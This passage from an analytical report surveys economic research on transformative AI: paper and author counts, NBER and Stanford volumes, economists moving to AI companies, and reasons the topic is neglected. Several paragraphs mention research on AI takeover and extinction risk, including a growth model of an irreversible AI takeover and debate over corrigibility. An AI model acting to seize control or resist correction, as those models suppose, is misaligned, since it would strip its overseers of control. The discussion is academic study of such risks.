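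A statement that went much further than "Act now" would have lost signatures, because economists disagree about specific policies. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers and 62% supported more generous unemployment insurance. Only 37% supported a universal basic income, and 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

Critics also attacked the word "steer", the only hint of a policy. Smith argues that nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted the end of human radiologists. This is a good argument against a committee that approves inventions one by one, but a weaker one against changing general incentives, which already favour some technologies over others. Karger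 and colleagues cite work arguing that tax systems encourage automation by letting firms deduct the cost of machines while taxing wages.

Acemoglu signed the statement after helping to revise it, and says he could not have signed the first draft. He wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, having argued for over a decade that companies should redirect AI towards helping workers. An economist can support this goal whether AI adds 0.66% to productivity over a decade, as Acemoglu projected, or causes explosive economic growth.

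Some who refused to sign the statement expect more from AI than it predicts. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a long-standing co-author of Brynjolfsson's, writing as geekway, found "may" and "could" too timid and considered an economic transformation somewhere between likely and certain, though not by 2030. The writer objected to building new controls before anyone knows what harm they should prevent, and proposed an alternative version that keeps the call for research but replaces steering with the ability to respond quickly. Someone who used the list of signatories to find economists who expect transformative AI would therefore include Acemoglu and miss this writer.

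## How many papers and authors there are

There is no authoritative count of papers on transformative AI or of the economists who write them. The number of people who sign a statement is a poor guide to how much research there is, because signing takes far less time than writing a paper, which can take years.

A full count of papers on transformative AI wouldn't be especially difficult to make. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, had language models read the acknowledgements of all 11,718 NBER working papers issued from 2018 through October 2026 and note which ones thanked a human assistant or mentioned using AI. The same models could read the papers themselves and pick out those on transformative AI. For now, the best figures are rough estimates from known papers and small samples, which the table gives as of early December 2026.

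| What counts | Papers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow:** transformative AI is the main subject | More than 30, probably under 300 | About 10–20 |
| **Middle:** the paper analyses a transformative scenario | More than 40, with no good upper limit | More than 50 |
| **Broad:** anything on AI | Nearly 900 new working papers a year | Probably thousands |

The narrow definition covers papers that are entirely about transformative AI, such as Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, and counts only economists who have made the topic a main subject of their research. The middle definition adds papers that treat a transformative scenario as one case among several, such as Aghion and colleagues' work on automation and growth, and counts anyone who has written at least one qualifying paper. The broad definition also includes Acemoglu's low projection of AI's economic effects and a study of students who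 misuse chatbots.

The minimum figures come from counting the works described above and the rest of the NBER volume on transformative AI. The count leaves out blog posts and treats successive versions of a paper as one. It is certainly too low, because it will have missed some relevant papers that attracted little notice. The upper limit of 300 comes from a sample of new working papers and is much less certain.

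The April 2026 estimate of fewer than a dozen economists is therefore about right for specialists, but at least four times too low for people who have published on the subject. (The commentator meant everyone who takes the possibility seriously, which is probably a larger group still.)

### The sixteen NBER studies

This count starts with the NBER volume because its editors asked every author to assume that transformative AI exists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as sixteen studies of how such AI reshapes the economy, but not all sixteen need the assumption. The table classifies each study by whether it depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in 2025, based on the summaries that Agrawal and colleagues give in the introduction.

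| Study | Subject | Depends on transformative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | Knowledge workers when firms can buy "genius on demand" | Yes |
| Benjamin Jones | What still slows research when AI intelligence is unlimited | Yes |
| Coyle and Poquiz | What GDP statistics miss, such as free digital goods | No |
| Athey and Scott Morton | Countries that import AI from monopolists | No |
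| Hadfield and Koh | Markets in which AI agents trade | Partly |
| Shahidi and colleagues | How AI agents lower the cost of doing business | Partly |
| Chatterji, Rock and Talamás | Competition when any start-up can use genius-level AI | Yes |
| Manning and Aguirre | Which American workers could adapt to losing their jobs | No |
| Restrepo | Wages when computers can do every job | Yes |
| Stevenson | Where people find meaning when machines do most valuable work | Yes |
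| Ludwig and colleagues | Algorithms that help people choose what they really want | No |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Whether AI could make central planning efficient | Yes |
| Mullainathan and Rambachan | How algorithms change scientific method | No |
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | Whether AI discourages people from producing new information | No |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Taxes when wages shrink and AI systems act autonomously | Yes |
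| Charles Jones | How much to spend on preventing extinction | Yes |

Eight of the studies in the table depend on transformative AI, six don't, and two are in between. If those two are counted as studies of existing AI, the split matches Tom Cunningham's impression that about half of the papers dealt with existing AI. Manning and Aguirre's study is clearly in that half. They estimate that 7.2 million workers in today's American workforce are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

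Other readers would classify some of these chapters differently. For instance, the monopolists in Athey and Scott Morton's chapter could be selling superhuman AI, which might increase the harm to importing countries. Still, even authors explicitly told to imagine transformative AI spent much of their effort on questions that don't require it. Counting every chapter because of the book's title would give about twice the right number. The eight studies that clearly qualify have fourteen authors in total.

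### A sample of new working papers

RePEc, an online index of economics research, is a better guide than a book on transformative AI to how common the subject is in economics generally. It sends out lists of new working papers by field, and Ben Greiner edits the list on artificial intelligence, usually once a week. His *Report NEP-AIN-2026-06-15* (2026) has fifteen papers, and judging by their titles, none is about transformative AI. The same is true of the papers in three other issues, *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25*, *Report NEP-AIN-2025-12-01* and *Report NEP-AIN-2025-11-10*.

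| Issue | Papers listed | About transformative AI, by title |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | 12 | 0, with one doubtful case |
| 1 December 2025 | 19 | 0 |
| 25 May 2026 | 21 | 0 |
| 15 June 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 0 |

The doubtful case is a paper by Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo on how socially minded firms should price and deploy AI. Most of the others are about AI that people already use. Their topics are coding tools, trading agents, radiologists who work with AI, exam results after ChatGPT's release, and which firms adopt AI first. Korinek, the field's most committed author, has two papers in the May issue, both written with Patrick McKelvey, but they are about measuring AI in economic statistics rather than about transformative AI.

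Papers about transformative AI probably make up less than 5% of Greiner's list, since none turned up among the 67 checked. If the share were 5%, a random sample of 67 would contain none only 3% of the time. A share of 2% is harder to rule out, because such a sample would then contain none 26% of the time. The issues average about 17 papers, or nearly 900 a year, so 5% would be about 45 papers a year.

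Some relevant papers also have titles that don't mention transformative AI. NBER's page for the Stanford conference lists nine of the papers, and four of those depend on transformative AI according to the table above. Two of the four have "Transformative Artificial Intelligence" or "AGI" in their titles. The other two titles, "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development" and "Public Finance in the Age of AI", could equally describe papers about current systems. If only half of the relevant papers can be identified by title, the limit doubles to 10%, or about 90 papers a year. Three years at that rate would produce 270 papers, which is the basis for the figure of 300 in the first table. The actual total is probably well below that, because the field was much smaller in 2024.

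This sample is small and covers about seven months, and a paper on growth theory might appear on one of RePEc's other lists instead. It would be risky to conclude more than that research on transformative AI is a small part of economists' research on AI.

AI itself has quickly become a common subject in economics. Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* reports a finding by Eamon Duede and co-authors that about 5% of economics papers are about AI or use it. That is ten times the share five years earlier, which means the share grew by nearly 60% a year. Growth in the total number of papers can't explain this increase. The economist who blogs as paulgp found that the number of NBER working papers grew by 9% a year between 2024 and 2026, up from 5% in the previous two years, while economics postings on the preprint site arXiv grew by 19% a year.

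The words "or use it" matter a great deal in that 5%. At least four of the fifteen papers in the June issue are about using language models to do social science, for example to sort survey answers or assign people to occupations. A study of housing that used a model in this way would count towards the 5% without being about AI at all. (About one NBER paper in twenty now carries a statement that its authors used AI, according to Wallsten. That is also 5%, but it measures something else.)

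If 5% of economics papers involve AI and at most a tenth of those are about transformative AI, then roughly one economics paper in 200 at most is about transformative AI, and the real share could easily be several times lower. NBER has issued about 1,300 working papers a year since 2018, so one in 200 would be six or seven a year. The Stanford conference alone produced eight qualifying studies in 2025, so a single event can noticeably change the total.

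### From Toronto to the 2025 volumes

NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in 2017. Most of the resulting book was about narrow systems, though Aghion and colleagues' chapter on growth and singularities was an exception. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, went further than most economists did at the time. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Kahneman told the conference that the brain is a computer made of meat, that "there is no magic there", and that computers would eventually be able to do nearly everything people can.

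Little followed for several years. Growiec published a model of hardware and software in 2019, Trammell and Korinek's survey first appeared in 2020, and Jones's first paper on extinction came out in 2023. Organised activity picked up in 2024 with a workshop at Asilomar in California and Threshold 2030, a meeting in Boston where economists, forecasters and AI policy researchers discussed how very rapid progress would affect the economy. That November, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) described an urgent need to understand transformative AI. The evidence it cited was an estimate that GPT-4, which already existed, could significantly affect at least half of the tasks in 19% of American jobs.

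The NBER held the workshop at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, with support from Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private research funder. Each paper had 20 minutes for presentation, 10 for a discussant and 20 for questions. This is an ordinary academic format, and it required economists from other specialities to read the work closely, which few had needed to do before.

Three months later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a second collection, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), under the same title as the NBER volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. It lists 21 contributions by 31 people. Only about eight of the contributions are by academic economists. Others are by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Five of the economists' contributions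 come from people who also wrote for the NBER volume, including Korinek and Lockwood, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet. The two books therefore include far fewer economists than the total number of names in their contents pages. The Stanford contributions are essays for a general audience, so they are useful evidence of interest in the subject but fit poorly in a count of research papers.

About four-fifths of the thirty-odd known papers that meet the narrow definition date from 2025 or 2026. This is partly because recent papers are easier to find and old ones drop out of discussion, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. A count made at the end of 2023 would have found perhaps five, so impressions of the field formed then are out of date.

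### The main authors

The table lists economists who have written several works on transformative AI or at least one that others in the field regularly discuss.

| Economist | Works | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*; *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* | University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic |
| Charles Jones | *The A.I. Dilemma*; *Past Automation and Future A.I.* | Stanford, on leave at Anthropic |
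| Philip Trammell | *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* | Stanford (in 2025) |
| Basil Halperin | *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*; *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* | University of Virginia |
| Jakub Growiec | *The Hardware-Software Model*; *The Economics of p(doom)* | SGH Warsaw School of Economics |
| Alex Imas | *The Economics of Intelligence* | University of Chicago, on leave at Google DeepMind |
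| Pascual Restrepo | *We Won't be Missed* | Yale |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* | Stanford |
| Ajay Agrawal | The same agenda; the "genius on demand" study | University of Toronto |
| Caleb Maresca | *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* | New York University |
| Robin Hanson | *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* | George Mason University |

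A reasonable count of specialists could be ten or twenty, because it isn't obvious which of these economists qualify. Korinek, Trammell, Halperin and Growiec surely do. Jones has mostly studied growth in general, but has written mainly about AI for the last few years. Restrepo studies automation, of which AGI is the extreme case, and Brynjolfsson and Agrawal study AI of every kind. Some people who work on the subject full time publish little under their own names. Cunningham, for example, is better known for criticising other economists' projections and helping to organise "We Must Act Now" than for a paper of his own.

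The literature depends heavily on very few authors. Korinek or Jones wrote or co-wrote about ten of the thirty-odd papers that meet the narrow definition.

Korinek began to specialise in the economics of transformative AI when the subject barely existed. Korinek finished a doctorate at Columbia in 2007, worked in IT and finance, and studied financial crises and capital flows, according to JVI's *Anton Korinek*. Korinek turned to AI in 2015, prompted by rapid progress in the technology and by becoming a parent. Cole reports that before joining the University of Virginia, Korinek warned future colleagues, "I am shifting my research towards AI," and that they were supportive. By 2024 Korinek was also leading work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation outside economics. Korinek joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025 and took a full-time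 post at the company in 2026.

### Where the work is done

Virginia and Stanford are the main academic centres. At Virginia, Korinek co-directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which he told Cole studies "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". The initiative also runs workshops where staff and students from other fields work through how advanced AI would affect their subjects. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab published the white paper and the Digitalist volume, and the university's economic policy institute hosted the NBER workshop. Researchers elsewhere are mostly individuals, such as Growiec in Warsaw and Maresca in New York.

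Much of the rest of the research happens outside universities. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic set up an institute in March 2026 to study the consequences of its own technology. The institute combines three existing teams, one of them economists, under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic hired Korinek to lead research on how transformative AI could change "the very nature of economic activity". Another founding hire, Zoë Hitzig, wrote the NBER study of central planning with Brynjolfsson and had previously worked at OpenAI. Jones joined later, and Imas went to Google DeepMind.

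Some non-profit organisations do closely related work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, employs Cunningham. According to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*, he was previously an economist at OpenAI, Facebook and Twitter and an assistant professor in Stockholm. Epoch AI, which built GATE, also collects data on chips, training runs and AI capabilities that economists use in their models. The Windfall Trust, which focuses on how the gains from AI might be shared, publishes a newsletter on new research, and its representative Anna Yelizarova contributed to the Digitalist volume.

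Joel Becker of METR, who describes himself as a former economist, complains in *Economists, mobilize* that many of the most influential economic thinkers on AI have left academic economics or never entered it. His examples include Cunningham, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the people behind GATE. Becker thinks the field is so shallow that a newcomer could make important contributions quickly, and that studying "yesterday's AI" is a poor use of economists' time. METR would like more help with these questions, but he is right about careers, so a search limited to university economists would miss a good part of the work.

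### What employment by AI companies does to independence

*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported in July that Korinek, Jones and Imas are all on leave from their universities. Nearly a third of the papers that meet the narrow definition have an author who now works for Anthropic, although Korinek and Jones wrote most of theirs before joining. Ben Golub, an economist who also runs an AI business, told Soumaya Keynes of the *Financial Times* that he sees 2026 as the year when elite academics suddenly began to regard AI companies as exceptionally valuable places to think. Keynes's column appeared in Arabic as *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* (2026).

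The simplest worry is that companies will suppress research they dislike. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that Exxon wouldn't let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change, and that AI companies are no different. Carson claims that former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check this. But former employees of social media companies have alleged, or leaked evidence, that their employers kept research on harm to users private.

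A company can also influence research through the questions its economists choose, without suppressing anything. Keynes asks why an AI company would promote a finding that its products make work less valuable or more exhausting, and cites a study of an earlier technology boom. It found that European papers using data from online platforms focused disproportionately on effects on consumers and neglected subjects such as workers' rights. Even if every one of those papers were accurate, readers would get a distorted picture. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thinks the influence reaches people whom no company has hired yet. He told Tiku that most of the researchers on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day.

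The companies' economists have reasonable answers to some of these concerns. Only the companies know in detail how people use their systems, and an economist who works there can press them to release that information. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on workers, expects the new recruits to do so, though she also worries about losing trusted experts who can speak freely. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told Keynes that his team published in advance its method for measuring disruption to the labour market, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Economists on leave also have to protect their reputations for when they go back. One economist Keynes interviewed doubted that grants from companies such as OpenAI were big enough to tempt senior academics to change their findings.

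Working with a company may also give economists some influence over it. Korinek saw serving on Anthropic's advisory council partly as a way to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating" (UVA Darden, 2025). But combining roles can be awkward. While on leave at Anthropic, Jones co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic says Jones does this as an independent expert.

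Economists who work outside AI companies may still receive funding from them. Microsoft helped to pay for the NBER workshop, and Anthropic says on its *Economics* page that it funds external research as well as doing its own. NBER's rule against policy recommendations prevents a sponsor from using a conference volume to get a particular law endorsed, but it doesn't affect which subjects get funded.

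Any bias among economists at AI companies is hard to correct for because nobody knows its direction. An AI company gains if investors believe that its technology will transform the economy and if voters believe that their jobs are safe, so an economist on its payroll might exaggerate AI's effects on growth and play down its effects on workers. But Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the Anthropic Institute include an extreme case in which nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, which would not reassure voters. McCrory also wants to find out whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) describes this as part of an effort to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. Outsiders would find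 it hard to tell whether the company ever decides against those interests.

The risk is greater for studies of confidential usage data than for growth models. Outsiders can't repeat those studies and don't see the results that stayed unpublished, whereas anyone can check the algebra in a growth model or replace its assumptions, whoever paid for it. Usage data also have limits. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, told Tiku that records of how people use a chatbot can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to be replaced by an AI agent.

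Working for companies could also affect how much research economists publish. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, find that AI researchers who move from universities to industry publish less and patent more. The same may not be true of economists, because they have little to patent and several of the company teams were set up specifically to publish. If it is true, the number of economists working full time on transformative AI could rise while the number of papers falls.

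Governments can reduce the dependence on AI companies by collecting the data themselves. Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, which will model AI's effect on the whole economy and commission outside research, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. More than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to give it data on how they use AI at work. The institute also plans to work with Anthropic and OpenAI, but employers can provide data on what happens to jobs and wages after they adopt AI, which the AI companies mostly can't see.

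## Why so few economists have published on it

At most about one economics paper in 200 is about transformative AI. People who have noticed this blame journal editors, doubts about the technology, a lack of data, or the way economists learn to think. Most of the evidence is testimony from people who tried to publish on the subject or who asked colleagues why they hadn't. The evidence is better for climate change, another subject that leading economics journals neglected for a long time.

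### Rejected papers

Growiec has described in detail how he tried to publish *The Economics of p(doom)*, his paper with Prettner on growth and extinction risk. Audiences liked it when the two presented it at several conferences and seminars, but journals then desk-rejected it seven times. *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the study of the future, turned it down because the topic was outside its scope. Another journal sent it to two referees. Both were hostile, one of them in four short sentences, and the editors rejected the paper.

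The referees objected that the paper's probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. They also found its definitions of alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) too abstract to act on, and its assumption that nobody could reverse an AI takeover too absolute. Growiec answered that measuring the probability of doom would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the argument doesn't need a particular probability, since even a very small one usually justifies more spending on safety.

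The referees' objections were more justified than Growiec acknowledged, because in Jones's spending model, spending is no longer worthwhile once the risk is small enough. But none of the objections Growiec reports concerns the paper's most fragile assumption, the scale on which it measures consumption, so the referees may have disliked the subject more than the model.

*Economic Modelling* eventually published the paper. Growiec still thinks that theoretical work on transformative AI, especially on its risks, is extremely hard to publish. He believes journals prefer empirical studies, even though AI changes so fast that the data always describe obsolete systems. He also suspects that editors are afraid of papers about extinction and have little to gain from publishing them, because nobody would be left to cite the prediction if it came true. Another researcher replied that about ten papers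 on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections, and that papers on surviving a nuclear winter were even harder to publish. If that is typical, part of the difficulty comes from writing about catastrophes in general.

These accounts show that publication is slow but possible, and they give editors' and referees' reasons for rejecting papers. Without a comparison group, they can't show that papers on transformative AI do worse than other papers. Seven desk rejections in a row would happen to one paper in 128 if journals desk-rejected half of all submissions, and to about one in five if they desk-rejected 80%. Authors also have more reason to write about a painful experience than an easy one. Growiec published on growth theory for years before turning to AI, so comparing his rejections before and after would be a start.

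Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which is also about extinction, came out in *American Economic Review: Insights*, so some editors are willing to publish on the subject. Growiec attributes the paper's publication to Jones's reputation. If he is right, getting published on the subject is hardest for young economists, who have no reputation yet and need publications most.

### What economists said at the workshops

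Most economists have never submitted a paper on transformative AI, so rejections can't be the whole explanation. At workshops on the subject in 2025, Tom Cunningham heard economists give four reasons for working on something else: they doubted that AI would progress quickly, thought existing AI deserved attention first, found the theory of transformative AI less interesting, or were afraid of looking credulous. We can't tell from his account how common each reason is, because it covers only what one person heard, and the least interested economists presumably didn't attend.

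Many economists doubt that AI will progress fast, but their doubt seems too mild to explain why so few study transformative AI. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists gave a 14% chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by the end of 2030. Economists regularly study less likely events with smaller consequences. Even a 2% chance would seem to justify more research than there is.

Firmer evidence that economists prefer to study existing AI comes from the NBER volume, whose contributors were asked to look beyond it. The introduction describes their assignment as "deliberately ambitious and provocative", yet about half of the papers didn't depend on AI becoming transformative. The preference is reasonable, because existing AI produces data, its effects on workers already matter to governments, and a study of it is less likely to turn out to be about something that never happened.

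Fear of looking credulous is harder to detect, since people who have it keep quiet. Becker says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with Cunningham that AI has a substantial chance (above 10%) of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should respond as urgently as they would to a world war or a pandemic. Becker hopes for a "preference cascade", in which each economist who speaks up makes it easier for the next. He doesn't name the professors, so others can't check his claim. If it is true, fear for one's reputation must matter apart from fear for one's career, since tenured professors can't lose their jobs over an eccentric research topic.

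Cunningham also noticed that Jones's paper, which argues for spending a large share of GDP on preventing extinction, got a muted response at the workshops. A proposal that large would normally start an argument. The muted response is equally consistent with the audience being embarrassed by the topic, unconvinced by the numbers, or unsure what an economist could add.

Some economists may never have imagined the scenario in any detail. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) says he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that "things would go bananas", a point he had read before but hadn't absorbed. Economists who study other subjects, such as hospitals, have had much less reason to ask the question.

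### Data, rigour and importance

Transformative AI doesn't exist, so economists can't estimate its effects from data, and economics has become more empirical. In *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals* (2026), Galofré-Vilà sorted by field all 7,628 articles that these journals published from 2000 to 2024. The share of theory fell, while the shares of development, labour and public economics grew. A single article in one of these journals can determine whether a young economist gets tenure, so young economists have good reason to choose topics with data.

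The trend is well documented, but it explains only part of why economists have neglected transformative AI. Journals still publish theory, and some of the relevant questions are empirical. Becker suggests randomised trials of AI on real technical work, surveys that follow the same technical workers over several years, and contests in which people and AI systems do difficult open-ended tasks under the same conditions. Each would help show how soon AI could speed up AI research. These studies are expensive and hard to do well, which may put economists off more than a lack of data does.

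The Nobel laureate George Akerlof makes a broader complaint in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020). He argues that the profession rewards "hard" research over "soft" and therefore neglects important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. On this scale physics is hard and history is soft, and within economics identifying cause and effect counts as especially hard, according to Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as ‘soft’*. This bias exists partly because a committee can judge whether a proof or a regression is correct more easily than whether a question matters. Economics also attracts people who like mathematics, and they later judge the next generation of economists.

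Akerlof's argument only partly applies to transformative AI. The growth models are as mathematical as most economic theory, but their assumptions are soft. An economist can prove what follows if machines replace people in every task, but can't prove that machines will do so or measure the probability that they will kill everyone. Growiec's referees criticized these assumptions.

Economists themselves seem to agree with much of the complaint. Andre and Falk surveyed almost 10,000 economic researchers in 2020 for *What's Worth Knowing?* (2021). When asked what economics needed more of, 56% chose important questions over rigorous identification of causes, and 74% wanted riskier research. Editors and referees of top journals were also dissatisfied with the current state of research. Perhaps the profession still doesn't reward importance and risk because each economist expects the others to judge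 by the old standards.

In the same survey, 60 per cent of respondents wanted theory to deal more with phenomena that economists have observed and less with general principles. A paper on transformative AI is important and risky, as most of these economists say they want research to be, but it is also theory about an economy that nobody has seen, which most of them want less of.

### Whether anything would be left to study

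One person who replied to the online commentator of April 2026 argued that economists take transformative AI seriously but have little to say about it. Economics is about allocating scarce resources, they said, and if AI kills everyone, there is nothing left to allocate. If AI is an ordinary technology, ordinary economics is enough. If it makes thinking abundant, the world changes so much that any model is a guess. They cited a June 2025 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which covers all three outcomes, as evidence that economists hadn't overlooked transformative AI.

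The last step is the weak one, because land, energy and chips would still be scarce in a world with abundant thinking, and somebody would own them. What land costs, who receives the rent and who should own the hardware are standard economic questions, and Restrepo's chapter and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka's paper on redistribution already deal with them.

A better version of the argument is that the theory can be too easy. If machines are assumed to do everything, rapid growth follows almost immediately. Critics of economists' writing on AGI have similarly said that choosing the assumptions is the hard part and solving the equations is comparatively trivial. A theorist who hopes to impress colleagues with a difficult proof might well find such work less interesting.

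Partial automation is harder to analyze, as the mistake in Aghion and colleagues' proof showed. Questions about ownership, taxes and the order in which tasks are automated are at least as hard. Economists who think there is "little to say" about the subject may think so because they haven't tried working on it.

### Whether economic training misleads people about AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI, and he blames four habits. By AGI he means a system that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, carrying out research and learning new skills.

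Byrnes has four complaints about how economists think about AGI. The first is that they divide the world into labour and capital, and put AGI under capital because it isn't human. They then think of it as they would an injection-moulding machine, although it would act much more like a worker. The second is that they expect markets to settle at an equilibrium. More workers don't make labour worthless in the long run, because people keep finding new things for workers to do, and products usually get cheaper to produce as more are made. Byrnes thinks AGI would have both properties, so he expects its cost to fall as production grows, demand to keep up, and the market to expand explosively. The third complaint is that economists treat GDP as a measure of how much the world has changed, and the fourth is that they think about trade without also asking whether a more powerful party would take what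 it wants by force.

Several people, including some economists, objected to this. One pointed out that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while price and quantity keep changing, and that economists have long studied growing economies. They also thought economists ignore the possibility of an AI coup because they don't expect AI to be capable of one, not because they confuse AI with a machine tool. Another noted that most academics, whatever their field, doubt that superintelligence is near. Byrnes accepted that economists are no more to blame than other groups, but maintained that years of studying real economies lead many of them to reject AGI as incoherent before they consider it.

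Other economists sided with Byrnes. Growiec said that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. Another economist blamed professional pride, saying that economists have spent two hundred years correctly telling a worried public that machines improve jobs overall, and now find it hard to recognise a possible exception.

The literature is evidence against a strong version of Byrnes's claim. Hanson counted intelligent machines as labour in the 1990s, and Trammell and Korinek get explosive growth from models that keep the usual division between labour and capital, so economists' tools evidently don't prevent them from reaching radical conclusions. The fourth complaint is better supported, because few economic models apart from Growiec and Prettner's model of an AI takeover allow AI to seize anything.

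Karger and colleagues' survey is a rough test of the weaker claim that economists underestimate AGI's effects. Economists and AI experts expected similar progress in AI, but economists forecast less growth from rapid progress than any other group, as Byrnes would predict. However, this may be because they know more about bottlenecks, or because cautious people choose to study economics. Byrnes's warning about GDP also applies, since someone could forecast modest growth and still expect an unrecognisable world. Surveying students before and after their first economics courses would be a much better test.

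### The comparison with climate change

In September 2019, Oswald and Stern's *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* reported a count of climate change articles in nine leading general economics journals. They searched for "climate", "carbon" or "warming" and removed irrelevant results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations. Of about 77,000 articles, 57 were about climate change, or roughly one in 1,350. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited of the nine, had never published one. Ghinoi's *Economics research and climate change* cites an earlier count, which found 63 articles in the top thirty economics journals between 1970 and 2006.

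Oswald and Stern left out the specialist journals. Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) reports a September 2021 search that included three of them and found 1,595 articles on climate change there. The search found 141 in the nine general journals, but the increase from 57 partly reflects its inclusion of short conference papers, which Oswald and Stern had excluded. Economists had therefore written a good deal about climate change, mostly where their colleagues in other fields wouldn't see it. Still, the neglect extended beyond the most famous journals. Rethinking Economics' *Economics Journals’ engagement in the planetary emergency* covers the top 300, and 71% of them devoted less than 1% of their articles to climate change between 2000 and 2019.

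Oswald and Stern suspected that economists wrote little about climate change because they were in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Economists want to please referees, who are other economists, and few of those work on climate change, so each economist avoids the subject because the others do. Oswald and Stern called on editors and senior professors to break the pattern.

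Two years later, Pestel and Oswald (2021) surveyed a network of labour economists for *Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?* They invited 1,754 members, and 281 replied. Of those who replied, 91% were concerned or very concerned about climate change, but 72% had never done research related to it. Those 203 people could give more than one reason for this.

| Reason for not working on climate change | Share who gave it |
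|---|---|
| Not enough time or resources | About 80% |
| Other reasons | 54% |
| No interest in the topic | 23% |
| Poor prospects of publication | 12% |
| Discouragement from their employer | 6.7% |
| Research would have no effect on society or policy | Under 4% |

Some respondents commented that they lacked expertise or mentioned the effort of entering a new field. Pestel and Oswald found the main answer, "not enough time", puzzling because two-thirds of their respondents were associate or full professors, who can study almost anything they like. But that answer usually means that something else seems more worthwhile, and a labour economist's next paper on wages takes far less work than a first paper on carbon. Pestel and Oswald say their results are compatible with the Nash equilibrium but don't prove it.

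The survey shows that economists can neglect a subject that nearly all of them worry about, so a shortage of papers on transformative AI is weak evidence that they dismiss it. Only 12% blamed publication prospects, so trouble with editors like Growiec's may discourage a few committed authors but have little effect on everyone else. But economists who never try to publish on the subject don't know how hard it is, and some of those who said they lacked time may have meant that the effort wouldn't be rewarded.

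Climate change should also have been the easier subject to take up, because it has a long record of measurements, a scientific consensus and effects that are already visible. Transformative AI has none of these, so one would expect fewer papers on it even if editors and colleagues were perfectly open-minded. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of economists why they don't study it. Pestel and Oswald's questionnaire on climate change was very short, and someone could repeat it about transformative AI in a few weeks.

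### Which explanations fit the growth of 2025 and 2026

Most of the known papers entirely about transformative AI date from 2025 or 2026. Economists' training, their taste for rigour and the mathematics of abundance hardly changed in those years, so they may keep the number of papers low but can't explain why it rose. The increase is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that there is little to say.

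The timing also counts against the claim that Acemoglu's low projection stifled the field, because his paper appeared in May 2024, just before the field's fastest growth. One economist who replied to the April commentator had been disappointed by colleagues' dismissive attitude well before the paper appeared, and Growiec called the paper a symptom of the lack of interest, not its cause.

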